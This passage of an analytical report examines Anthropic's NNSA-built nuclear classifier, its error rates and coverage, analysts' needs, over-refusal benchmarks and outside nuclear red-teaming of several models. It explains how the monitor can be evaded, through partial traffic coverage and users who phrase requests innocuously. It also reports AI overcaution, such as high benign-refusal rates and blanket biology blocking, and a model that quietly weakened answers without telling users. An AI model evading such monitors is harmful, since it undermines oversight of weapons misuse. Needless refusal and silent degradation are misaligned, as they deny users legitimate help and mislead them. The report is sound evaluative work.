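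If safeguards specialists independently labelled the same prompts and disagreed with NNSA on 10% of them, the classifier, which differs from NNSA on 3.8%, would agree with the specialists on between 86% and 94%. No classifier could fully agree with both groups, so someone would have to decide whose view to follow. Anthropic's arrangement followed NNSA's view from the start, because NNSA wrote the indicators, supplied the examples and then confirmed the results.

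There is a reasonable case for relying on NNSA's judgement about weapons. Its staff know which details matter in a weapons programme, and most outside experts do not. If a panel of professors outvoted them on a question about weapon design, the classifier would probably get worse. The case is much weaker for benign prompts, where it is more useful to know what engineers, inspectors and researchers normally ask than to know about weapons. Anthropic does not mention consulting any of these groups in its announcement.

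A classifier also needs a threshold, the score above which a conversation counts as concerning. Anthropic refers to the classifier's "scores", so the system probably rates each conversation on a scale and the company chooses the threshold. Lowering it would catch more of the 5.2% but also flag more harmless conversations. Anthropic described the choice as between refusing legitimate nuclear engineering coursework and inadvertently helping bad actors, and judged that its classifier "appears to strike the right balance". The right balance depends on how bad each error is, however, and NNSA and a university lecturer could reasonably disagree about that even if they agreed on every label.

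### The classifier on real conversations

The classifier monitors only a share of Claude's traffic, and Anthropic did not say how large that share was. If it covered 10% of conversations, it would detect only about 9.5% of the concerning ones. Someone who held ten concerning conversations would have roughly a 63% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming that each conversation had the same independent chance. Partial monitoring is therefore some obstacle to a person who keeps coming back, but little obstacle to someone who needs only one answer or who asks in a way the classifier consistently misses.

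Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news, after "recent events in the Middle East" had drawn attention to nuclear weapons. It did not name the events, but it was writing two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. People following that story would naturally have asked about enrichment, underground plants and how close Iran was to a bomb, and much of this vocabulary would also appear in a conversation with someone who wanted to build one.

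Anthropic found the mistakes through what it calls hierarchical summarisation, a second step that reviews several flagged conversations together. A single message about an enrichment plant is ambiguous, but if a reviewer sees it beside others from the same week that mention the same places and air strikes, the likely explanation is that people have been reading the news. Anthropic says this context was enough to identify the exchanges as harmless.

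Reviewing flagged conversations together probably works most easily for questions about the news, since thousands of people ask similar things at once. An analyst who studies one country's centrifuge programme may be the only person asking about it that month. Grouping that analyst's conversations could even be counterproductive, because months of technical questions may look more suspicious together than any one of them does alone. The outcome would depend on whether the reviewing system recognises this kind of work.

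Anthropic also labels real conversations differently from test prompts. NNSA confirmed the correct labels for the test prompts, but Anthropic labeled the Middle East conversations itself. NNSA presumably never saw them, because the arrangement was meant to keep users' data away from the agency. This hardly matters for a question about the news, but in a hard technical case, Anthropic's reviewers may not know enough about weapons to judge the conversation, and NNSA's experts are not allowed to see it.

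Anthropic gave one example as evidence that the classifier catches real problems. The classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were testing Claude and did not know the classifier was running. They could not have shaped their prompts to suit it, which makes this a better check than a demonstration. But the prompts were meant to be alarming, and a person intending real harm would try to sound like a student.

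Anthropic concluded that real traffic was "more complex and surprising" than the test data but that the classifier still performed well. It published no figures for real traffic, such as how many conversations the classifier flagged or how many of those Anthropic later judged benign, and did not say whether any user lost an account.

The AI Now Institute reports that Khlaaf extends her objection from the tests to the classifier, which she considers moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. That would follow if the classifier's only purpose were to stop Claude from leaking secrets. But Anthropic can also learn from a flag that a user may be trying to develop a weapon, which is worth knowing even if Claude's answers were useless. Similarly, police would want to know about someone who tried to buy explosives from a shop that doesn't sell them. The flag's value then depends on whether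 the classifier is right about the user's purpose, so false alarms still matter.

### Trust and the case for secrecy

In the same WIRED article as Khlaaf's objection, Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, welcomed the cooperation between AI companies and the government. But he warned that with classified subjects there is always a danger of putting a lot of trust in the people who decide what goes into the classifiers. He also wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which risk it was worried about.

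His second point is relevant to the first. An outsider can judge a list of indicators only by asking what it is for. A list meant to catch an amateur with a physics textbook would differ from one meant to catch a government laboratory with a specific technical problem, and the two would wrongly flag different innocent people. Anthropic's description, "concerning conversations about nuclear weapons development", covers both cases.

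There are good reasons to keep the list secret. If it were published, anyone who wanted to avoid a flag could leave out whatever was on it. The list might also teach readers something about weapons. NNSA's staff chose the indicators because they are characteristic of real weapons work, so even a list of unclassified topics would show which parts of a huge public literature the experts consider revealing. Cleared staff are forbidden to point out such things in a library book, and publishing the list would come close to doing so.

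The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, is similarly cautious. On its web page *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, which sets out its plans for nuclear risks, the Forum warns that publications about AI and nuclear threats may create "information and attention hazards". An information hazard is harm from spreading true information, and an attention hazard is harm from drawing people's notice to a danger they had overlooked. The Forum will therefore release material only after specialists have reviewed it.

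These arguments apply to the indicators, and much less to how NNSA and Anthropic made and tested the list. The two organizations could partly answer Stephenson by saying how many benign prompts covered medicine and how many covered arms control, which NNSA offices took part, or how often two officials disagreed about the same prompt.

The industry already has a model for this in biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes three tiers that the nonprofit proposed in March 2025 for sharing the results of biological safety tests. Developers would publish some information, show some only to trusted experts, and keep the rest private. The middle tier would suit the nuclear list well. Because the list is controlled rather than classified, NNSA could in principle show it to a vetted safeguards specialist without a security clearance, as it did with Anthropic's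 engineers. At least one person outside the partnership could then judge whether the indicators describe other safeguards specialists, and people trying to evade the classifier would learn nothing.

### The offer to other developers

In its announcement, Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, hoping the partnership would be a "blueprint" for any AI developer. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

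A competent engineering team could build a classifier from a list of indicators without much trouble, and could generate synthetic prompts as Anthropic did. But the team would first need the list, which NNSA controls, and then cleared NNSA staff with time to check the results. Anthropic acknowledged this dependence when it described other developers adopting similar measures "in partnership with NNSA". An American company might get NNSA's help, but a Chinese one almost certainly could not. The method is also of little use for models that anyone can download, since people who run a model on their own computers can leave the classifier out.

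The Forum was a natural place to take the offer. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and its board also includes people from Amazon and Meta. In March 2025, five months before the classifier became public, its member companies signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, including nuclear ones. A method for building a classifier does not clearly fit any of those categories, but the companies already had a working channel for confidential exchange.

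Nuclear risk was not yet a large part of the Frontier Model Forum's work. The Forum's December 2025 report listed four workstreams, on biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and companies' frameworks for managing severe risks. The month before, a research fund it manages had awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. The report did not mention Anthropic's classifier.

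The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, published its first substantial nuclear work, *Research Update* (2026), on 30 January 2026. The Forum had held a series of workshops for it with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, attended by specialists in AI and in nuclear security, the protection of nuclear material and facilities against theft and attack. The experts said at the outset that it was hard to make progress on the risks without deep nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The Forum therefore set weapons development aside and concentrated on the theft of material that could be used in a weapon and the sabotage of nuclear facilities, earlier steps that its members could study without classified information.

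Within six months, the Forum, which Anthropic had chosen to spread its method, decided to work on a different problem. Its reasons were partly practical, but it also argued that the main obstacle to acquiring a nuclear weapon is getting hold of the material, and that hazardous knowledge matters less. It suggested that strengthening the physical and computer security of nuclear sites might therefore do more good than concentrating on what AI models can do. On that view, a classifier for conversations about weapons development addresses a less important part of the risk.

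The two approaches could complement each other, but they would need different indicators. The experts at the workshops worried that an AI model might piece together scattered public facts about a site, help plan an attack, or write convincing messages to deceive the site's staff. Such conversations might contain little that sounds nuclear. The Forum noted that, unlike in biology or chemistry, it can be difficult to distinguish harmful knowledge specific to the nuclear field from general threats to infrastructure. A list of indicators for weapons development could easily miss a conversation about a building's security. Anthropic's other classifiers may cover that risk, but neither Anthropic nor NNSA has said whether the nuclear indicators do.

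The Forum mentioned classifiers only briefly, as one of several measures developers could consider, and linked to Anthropic's account. It described them as a way "to flag keywords", which is much cruder than what Anthropic claims to have built. A keyword filter could not tell a news reader from a weapons designer. The update names no company that has adopted the method, but another developer may have done so without announcing it, since companies have little reason to advertise exactly what they monitor. The Forum also listed plans for shared tests of nuclear security risks that would require no sensitive or classified information. Other developers could use these much more easily than a list they have to request from NNSA.

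Anthropic has also said little more about how the classifier performs. At the end of October 2026, its account of the method still gave only the preliminary figures from the previous year and described the classifier as an experimental addition covering a percentage of traffic. Changes since then in the models, the users and the news could each have affected the error rates.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) groups operations the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas, which include biological misuse and conventional weapons but not nuclear weapons. Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases, so a serious attempt to get help with a nuclear weapon would probably have qualified. The absence of such a case may mean that nobody made a serious attempt, which would not be very surprising. It may also mean that the classifier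 missed one, or that Anthropic reported one to the authorities without publishing it.

That September Anthropic also released *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), on new tests of tasks such as engineering drones to strike a moving target. The company reported that models could do some military and intelligence work that had previously required scarce, highly trained experts, and it cited a new classifier among the measures needed in response. Anthropic thus explained why it monitors conversations about conventional weapons by telling the public what its models could do, whereas it has described its nuclear monitoring without publishing the test results behind it.

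## What arms control, nuclear safeguards and open-source analysts need to ask

Analysts who study a nuclear weapons programme use much the same words as someone who wants to start one. The labels NNSA confirmed for Anthropic's classifier therefore matter more to arms control researchers, nuclear safeguards specialists and open-source analysts than to hospital physicists, whose questions about isotopes rarely resemble questions about building a weapon.

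Arms control, nuclear safeguards and open-source analysts have all begun to try AI models in their work. Almost nobody would object to their basic questions, but their follow-up questions are harder to judge.

### Arms control: a warhead in a sealed container

Much arms control research starts from treaty texts. Pan (2023), in *ChatGPT*, questioned the chatbot soon after its release about treaties between the United States and Russia. It gave a surprising number of accurate facts and took no side on which country was responsible for violating or ending the treaties.

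*Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* (Bajema, 2024), a primer for policymakers and diplomats, lists treaty negotiation and verification among the tasks AI could support. It gives practical instructions for using several chatbots, including Claude, and for uploading documents to them. A diplomat could follow these instructions to compare two drafts of a treaty.

Bajema wrote the primer at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), a research centre in California. CNS (2023) surveyed the centre's own AI projects and described a different approach, in which its scientist in residence, Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, was exploring whether agent-based models could help with arms control negotiations and verification. These models simulate many actors that follow rules and react to one another. A researcher might use one to see how often a state would cheat without being caught under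 different inspection rules.

Verification becomes technical when a treaty limits warheads. Missiles and bombers are large enough to count, but a warhead sits in a container, and its owner will not let a foreign inspector see the design. The inspector, for their part, has no reason to believe what the owner says is inside. A researcher new to this problem might ask a chatbot:

*How could inspectors confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead without learning how the warhead is designed?*

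In outline, the published answer is to measure the object with an instrument that shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. The hard part is convincing both countries that nobody has tampered with the instrument.

### Nuclear safeguards: plutonium missing on paper

To find out whether material is missing, safeguards specialists start with a stock count:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

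Suppose a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 990 kg. It should have 60 kg left. If the staff measure only 57 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. But if the measurements of what came in are uncertain by 0.5%, that uncertainty alone is 5 kg, so the missing 3 kg may never have existed. The IAEA uses 8 kg as the amount of plutonium with which it cannot rule out a bomb. At a plant ten times the size, the same measurement uncertainty would be 50 kg, and the stock count could not show whether someone had taken 8 kg.

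Inspectors therefore want to monitor a reprocessing plant as it runs, as well as count its stock. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) reports that researchers at the Department of Energy's Sandia and Pacific Northwest national laboratories were developing an AI model to find anomalies in a plant's process data and alert IAEA inspectors to possible diversion. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. The IAEA also sees potential in using AI to review footage from its surveillance cameras.

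A detector like this is not a chatbot, so Claude's nuclear boundary does not affect it directly. It could affect the people who build the detector, if they use Claude to write code or read up on the subject. One of them might ask:

*Why might a reprocessing plant's records show missing plutonium when nobody has taken any?*

A detector needs examples of what it is meant to detect, and real diversions are rare, so its designers probably have to simulate them. To do that, they need to ask what a slow theft would look like in the data, and the answer could also help a thief.

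### Open-source analysis: a sum from an IAEA report

At CNS, Jeffrey Lewis led a team that tracked nuclear developments with commercial satellite images and other public material, while Ian Stewart experimented with using language models to analyse text. Much of the text in this field is official and repetitive. An analyst might want to extract the same figure from ten years of IAEA reports and convert it into a unit that newspaper readers can understand.

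The usual unit is the significant quantity, which is the IAEA's name for the yardstick that puts plutonium at 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. In a report to its board in September 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June, when Israel began its attacks. An analyst could ask:

*How many significant quantities are there in 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%?*

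Only 60% of the uranium is uranium-235, so the sum is:

440.9 × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 ÷ 25 = 10.6 significant quantities

Someone who skipped the first step would get 17.6 and overstate the stock by two-thirds. A significant quantity is a benchmark for inspectors, so the result does not mean that Iran had ten bombs, a working design, or access to the material after the bombing.

Analysts need to check a model's answers because a wrong answer can look just like a right one. In Pan's tests, ChatGPT invented a nuclear fuel plant in the Kazakh town of Stepnogorsk, along with its annual capacity, a quotation from its director and links to sources that did not exist. It withdrew the claim when Pan objected. Pan then claimed, as a trap, that Kazakhstan had two fuel plants, and the chatbot's answer included the invented plant again. Models have improved enormously since 2023, but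 analysts are still responsible for any false accusation they publish against a government, even if a chatbot wrote it.

### Two ways of judging the same question

The table shows how two hypothetical reviewers working for an AI developer might judge the three sample questions and two harder ones. The classification reviewer asks whether an answer would involve controlled information, and the verification reviewer asks whether it would help someone verify or expose a weapons programme.

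| Question | Classification reviewer | Verification reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| How many significant quantities are in the reported stock? | Answer; the figures are official | Answer |
| Why might records show missing plutonium when nobody has taken any? | Answer in general terms | Answer |
| How could inspectors confirm a warhead without learning its design? | Explain the principle, but be careful with measurements | Answer, with enough detail to compare methods |
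| What would a slow diversion look like in a plant's data? | Probably withhold | Answer, at least for a known specialist |
| Is this leaked description of a foreign centrifuge plant plausible? | Withhold | Answer; this is the analyst's job |

They agree on the uranium sum because the IAEA published its estimate deliberately and the rest is arithmetic. The classification reviewer would still want the model to stop there, because American intelligence agencies may have their own, possibly classified, estimate of the same stock. A cleared official could not answer if the analyst then asked whether the IAEA's figure was right.

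On the warhead question, the two reviewers disagree about how much detail to give. The principle of a pass-or-fail instrument is public, but an arms control researcher will soon want to know what the instrument measures and how a fake might fool it. Some accurate answers would involve the properties of real warheads, which are close to the core of what Restricted Data covers. The reviewers might therefore both approve the first reply, about the principle, but disagree about the third, about how a fake might fool the instrument.

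Classification and verification reviewers differ most over a leaked document. A leak does not declassify anything, so it makes no difference to the classification reviewer that the document is already online. The verification reviewer sees that as the reason to examine it, because other people will quote the document whether or not it is genuine, and somebody should check that it is.

The "no comment" policy stops cleared staff from giving plausibility checks, so an official who has followed it for years might well label a chatbot's "yes, that looks right" as concerning. But a chatbot's opinion is much weaker evidence than an official's. Claude has no security clearance, and if it finds a passage plausible, that doesn't show that the US government does.

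At least one public benchmark for AI models includes something like the classification reviewer's caution. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a set of 1,235 hostile tasks in English and Korean, has an information leakage category that tests whether a model treats requests for sensitive military or infrastructure information as "encyclopedic". The paper's stated concern is that models may have memorised documents accidentally exposed online. This is reasonable, but a researcher who tracks North Korean missile bases asks for sensitive military information every day. Training a model to do well in this category could make it less helpful to that researcher.

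The verification reviewer's test is also flawed, because almost any technical detail would help an inspector somewhere. Even a complete weapon design would make weapons parts easier to recognise, so a model that applied only this test would refuse nothing. The classification reviewer's test has the opposite flaw, since it leaves out what the answer is for. A sensible boundary needs both tests, and somebody has to decide how much harm a given benefit is worth.

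### The case that NNSA represents them

Besides its weapons work, NNSA pays for much of the American work on nuclear safeguards and treaty verification, and Sandia was helping to build the diversion detector for the IAEA. If Anthropic's partners consulted the right people at Sandia, they could have heard from specialists who deal with safeguards questions in their daily work.

The agency also does work that resembles open-source analysis. Pan and Cheng report that NNSA has used AI for years to monitor nuclear testing and proliferation by US adversaries. It has also worked on tools to detect secret production of fissile material, identify illicit purchases and track technical research that could serve a weapons programme. People who build such tools know the legitimate reasons someone might have for asking about a foreign centrifuge hall.

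Anthropic's own description is also somewhat reassuring. It lists policy, along with energy and medicine, as a benign subject, and a question about counting warheads under a treaty is plainly about policy. A later passage mentions education and research, and most analysts would call their work research.

NNSA's specialists know better than outsiders which details are dangerous. If a developer let analysts set the limits, the decision would fall to people with their own interest in fuller answers.

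### The case that it does not

The list of benign subjects leaves out the most difficult kind of benign conversation. Questions about energy, medicine and education can usually be separated from weapons development, since someone can ask about a power station without mentioning weapons. But an open-source analyst asking about a secret weapons programme is asking about weapons development. Anthropic says "policy" is benign, but a conversation about anomalies in plutonium data may not involve policy.

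Specialists inside NNSA also have little reason to notice when a commercial chatbot fails outsiders. They have classified systems, colleagues who know the answers and, as Pan and Cheng describe, their own AI tools. A researcher at a small institute may be studying the same reprocessing plant with public documents and a chatbot subscription and, unlike the NNSA specialists, depends on Claude for answers about it.

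No outside analyst is known to have helped set the labels either. CNS wrote in 2023 that its experts were talking to leading technology firms and regulators about what alignment, the effort to make AI behave as intended, might mean in nonproliferation. These talks included red-teaming and assessing whether models could help people acquire weapons. CNS did not name the firms. But red-teamers look for answers that a model should have withheld, so a developer could consult nonproliferation centres in this way without asking them which questions the model should answer.

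The more nuclear conversations someone has with Claude, the more likely the classifier is to wrongly flag at least one. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of benign nuclear conversations at random. Someone who has three such conversations a year has a 3% chance of at least one wrong flag, while an analyst who has 500 would expect five. The real numbers would be lower because the classifier monitors only part of Claude's traffic. But even if it covered only a tenth of conversations, the analyst would have a 39% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once a year.

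The classifier's mistakes are unlikely to be random, though, which makes matters worse for specialists. Suppose, hypothetically, that specialists hold 1% of all benign nuclear conversations, and that the classifier wrongly flags 30% of theirs and 0.1% of everyone else's. Its overall false-positive rate would be only 0.4%, but specialists would receive three-quarters of the false alarms. A test with 85 benign prompts in the same proportions, about as many as Anthropic seems to have used, would contain roughly one specialist question and produce no false positives about 71% of the time.

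NNSA probably represents some of these groups better than others. Its safeguards staff share the IAEA's aims and ask many of the same questions as safeguards specialists elsewhere, so their judgement is a fair substitute if anyone asked for it. It can speak for arms control researchers except where warhead measurements are secret. Open-source analysts are the worst served, because they publish what they find and an agency with secrets has reason to be wary of that. Some of their more useful work may also contradict the US government's account of a foreign programme.

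Developers could consult arms control, safeguards and open-source analysts while still taking NNSA's advice. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* argues that AI laboratories have become powerful actors whose decisions about releasing models can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction. If that is right, the people who study those weapons can reasonably expect AI companies, as well as the government, to consult them.

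### How often models refuse benign nuclear questions

The closest public measurement is *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. *FORTRESS* pairs each of 500 hostile prompts with a benign one on a similar subject and measures how many of the benign prompts each model refuses. Forty-seven of the pairs concern radiological and nuclear weapons.

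Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model NNSA was due to test in late 2024, refused 109 of the 500 benign prompts (21.8%), the highest rate among the 26 models, which refused 4.3% on average. This widely used model refused too much, but it also gave the least dangerous help in response to hostile prompts. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, refused only three benign prompts and gave the most dangerous help.

These totals cover everything from fraud to terrorism. For five models that anyone can download, Knight and colleagues give separate results for the 180 benign prompts on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive subjects. The largest Llama 3.1 model, from Meta, refused eight of the 180, and DeepSeek-R1 refused none. In their main results, they do not separate out the 47 nuclear prompts, which would be a small sample. A model that answered all 47 could still have a true refusal rate of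 up to about 6%.

Later Claude models refused far less often. On Scale AI's *Fortress*, a public ranking that adds a private set of prompts, the refusal rate is 21.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.5% for Claude Opus 4. The newer entries, including Claude Opus 4.6, have scores for dangerous answers but none for refusals. Developers can therefore compare their latest models on dangerous answers, but the public can't see whether the models that give fewer of them also refuse users more often.

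The benign prompts are also easier than an analyst's questions. They ask for historical or educational information. In the published example, one prompt asks for a modernised version of a famous robbery, and its benign counterpart asks for an account of the robbery as it happened in 1950. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the red-teamers who wrote the prompts lacked the deep specialist knowledge that real malicious actors have. The red-teamers presumably lacked a safeguards inspector's knowledge too.

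General tests of excessive refusal are even further from the subject. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) used five of them, including PHTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words. Knight and colleagues note that such tests usually deal with discrimination, violence and fraud. *ROK-FORTRESS* is more useful because it covers nuclear threats and pairs every hostile task with a benign one that has similar keywords. It can also show whether a model treats Korean speakers differently, which would matter to analysts who work from Korean documents.

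None of these benchmarks measures how often a model refuses requests from working nuclear analysts. They can also count a partial answer as a full one. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* counts a benign prompt as over-refused only if the model refuses it, so a reply to the warhead question that described the politics of inspection but left out the instrument would probably count as a success.

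Early accounts by nuclear specialists describe problems other than refusals. In 2023, Pan's main worry for researchers was that models invent facts. The summary of Bajema's primer, a year later, lists hallucinations, biased data, privacy and misuse, but not excessive refusals. This is weak evidence that refusals were not a serious problem for most of these specialists at the time. We can infer little from it about 2026, when models can do much more and developers have added separate classifiers.

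### A comparison from biology

Biologists have objected to AI safeguards much more visibly. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users but did it anyway, because it judged that Fable 5 could seriously help someone develop a biological weapon.

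The errors fell very unevenly. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that the safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, found that they fired at the start of essentially every session he opened in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". One user's complaint cannot establish a pattern, but it shows that the average may be a poor guide to how often a particular expert will trigger the safeguards.

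Users also complained about earlier models. In a May 2026 forum thread, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, users reported that Claude had paused chats about the virus and offered to continue with an older model. One participant defended the pauses, arguing that nobody could tell an amateur disease researcher from a home-grown bioterrorist without an interview. The same argument could apply to someone asking about plutonium records.

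Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* reports that the US Department of Health and Human Services told its employees to stop using Claude, while ChatGPT and Gemini remained available. A government researcher who could not get an answer from Claude after that may have been barred from using it, which isn't evidence about Claude's safeguards even though the result for the researcher was the same.

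Anthropic eased the biology restrictions in August 2026. It rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Patients asking about laboratory results and students asking about cells benefited most. Anthropic still blocked questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

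An improvement like this can fail to help specialists. Suppose that 10 of every 100 blocked questions had come from professional researchers. After an 85% cut, 15 would remain blocked, and if those included all 10 from researchers, they would make up two-thirds of the total. Anthropic's remedy is to verify users. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards, and the company promised a similar route to its most capable models. A nuclear version could admit an IAEA inspector or an analyst at a known institute, though independent analysts without an employer to vouch for them might struggle to qualify.

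Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 told users when its biology and cybersecurity safeguards had moved them to another model. This helped the biologists, and Famulare could complain because he could see the switch. A separate restriction weakened the model's answers to AI researchers without their being told, and critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asked or openly refuse. A nuclear analyst whose conversation has only been flagged doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

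### A test with analysts' own questions

A better test would start with questions that analysts in the three groups have already had to answer for published work. Researchers could invite them to submit those questions with the answers they eventually found. Natural volunteers would include the mid-career national security professionals in an AI training programme run by the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit. The programme's first group went on the Bay Area visit that Murphy described.

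The organisers would then decide how a model should respond before seeing any model's answers. The blog post *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* recommends this and suggests several kinds of correct response, depending on the request: a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, a question to clarify what the user wants, or a firm refusal. It also distinguishes refusing for safety from declining because the evidence is missing. An analyst would welcome the second kind of response when there was too little evidence to tell whether a plant existed.

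A classification expert and a verification specialist should separately assign the intended response to each question and publish how often they disagreed. The classification expert could keep secrets out of the question set by removing questions before anyone ran it, without giving reasons. If the expert removed a third of the questions that open-source analysts had used in published work, for example, that number would show everyone how much the two professions disagree.

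The test would also need to include whole conversations, because the hard question usually comes third or fourth. Specialists would have to grade the replies, because a program that checks for refusals would not notice that an answer left out the essential number, and it might accept an answer that described a fuel plant that doesn't exist.

A study with about 280 questions from analysts and 280 from ordinary users would detect the difference between a 5% and a 1% refusal rate four times out of five, if the questions were independent. Questions from the same analyst tend to be similar, so a careful study would collect more, from as many people as possible. It would still be small enough for several universities to afford.

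Outsiders could do all of this except count the flags. Anthropic would have to run the same conversations through its nuclear classifier and report how many it flagged as concerning, with one total for each group of analysts and one for ordinary users. Anthropic would not need to identify the flagged conversations, so the totals would reveal very little about the indicators.

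## Nuclear tests of AI models by outside specialists and contractors

Specialists outside the weapons laboratories were testing AI models on nuclear questions more than a year before NNSA first tested Claude. They had no classified information to check the answers against, but developers have been able to publish much more about these tests than Anthropic has about NNSA's.

### GPT-4 in 2023

OpenAI picked a group of outside experts to test GPT-4 in the months before its release in March 2023. The group included specialists in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads for arms control, according to *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...* (Gaulkin, 2023). It also included Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who studied how AI might affect the risk of accidental conflict between countries.

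OpenAI wanted to know whether GPT-4 could give people the information they needed to develop, acquire or disperse nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. Kahn spent about ten hours on her tests, mostly with a version that lacked the usual safety training. She was looking for anything that made GPT-4 much more dangerous than Google. Nobody rigorously compared the model's speed with that of other research methods, so the testers could offer only their impressions of how they compared.

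The testers worried mainly that GPT-4 saved time. It could produce hard-to-find public information and explain it to someone without training. It could also criticise a user's plan for acquiring materials and point to companies that were more likely to break American export rules. Kahn herself was not alarmed, and saw the model as one more tool for people who already meant harm.

OpenAI said it had reduced such answers in the released version through "technical mitigations, and policy and enforcement levers", but that many risks remained. It gave few examples about weapons and did not explain which nuclear answers had changed, so readers could not tell what the warhead specialist had found. Sarah Shoker, an OpenAI researcher who worked on this part of the testing, said the company was trying to inform well-meaning readers without informing bad actors.

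For o1, a reasoning model from 2024, OpenAI recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects and screened them for experience in industry and government. The specialists studied the company's risk thresholds and then worked with an unreleased version of the model that had not been trained to refuse requests. A poor answer from such a version is most likely due to a gap in the model's knowledge. Anthropic has not said whether NNSA tested a similar version of Claude.

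### Google's unnamed testers

Google has used outside testers since its first Gemini models. In *Gemini* (2023), its report on those models, Google wrote that each group designed its own tests and wrote its own report. The groups had access for several weeks and mostly left the safety filters on, because Google wanted to see what an ordinary user would get. Google's tests came closer to measuring what a model will tell someone who has not bypassed the filters, while OpenAI's tests of o1 were better suited to measuring what a model knows.

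An external group also tested Gemini 2.5 on radiological and nuclear risks. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the group began with single questions about every stage of a possible attack, then held longer conversations on the riskiest topics. It graded the answers on accuracy, whether someone could act on them, and whether they had both peaceful and harmful uses. The answers were accurate but had too little technical detail to act on.

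The group did not measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it. An accurate answer provides no uplift if the same facts are on the first page of a web search.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's own tests of the model, in which experts played out attack scenarios stage by stage and compared the model's help with a short summary of what the internet alone offered. The answers on biology, chemistry and radiology mostly saved time and lacked the detail needed to act on them. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable, but contained little that was not already on the web.

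Outside testers also rated Gemini 3 Pro's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. They found its answers too incomplete and too hard to act on to provide significant uplift. Google called this consistent with its internal results, although its own experts had found the nuclear answers generally actionable. Both groups may be right, since they used different questions and the outside grade also covered radiological risks. Google published neither set of questions, so readers cannot check whether these differences explain the results.

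Google did not name the testers either. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, was disappointed by how little the company disclosed about external testing and saw no reason to withhold the institutions' names. Names would help readers judge whether the testers knew about weapons, reactors or neither. Amazon has named its nuclear contractor since at least 2025, which suggests that secrecy about nuclear weapons does not require keeping testers anonymous.

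### Amazon and Nemesys Insights

Amazon hired Nemesys Insights, a company that assesses the national security risks of AI models, to test its Nova models. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes an exercise in which eight specialists, working in two teams, spent six hours drawing up and refining plans for two scenarios, one radiological and one nuclear. Amazon did not report what the specialists found.

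Amazon's next report, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), assessed the company's most capable model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, but the tests included no nuclear questions. Nemesys scored the model's responses to 120 prompts, all about biology, and the automated tests covered biology and chemistry. Anyone who read only the summary would probably have assumed that the model had been tested on nuclear questions too.

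In January 2026 Amazon reported a much larger study, the Nemesys exercise, in which nearly 800 people took part. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) summarises the exercise in one paragraph. Nova 2.0 Lite stayed below Amazon's threshold for nuclear risk, but it improved the scientific and technical parts of radiological plans. In response, Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring on radiological topics.

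The same report describes a chemistry test that would be useful in the nuclear field. Experts classified 105 chemicals as dangerous, safe or contested, wrote correct answers to questions about the safe ones, and set out when the model should refuse questions about the dangerous ones. The test therefore penalises a model for being unhelpful as well as for being reckless. A nuclear version could have a contested category for questions on which NNSA and outside analysts disagree, such as how a slow diversion of plutonium would look in a plant's records.

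### The smuggling study of July 2026

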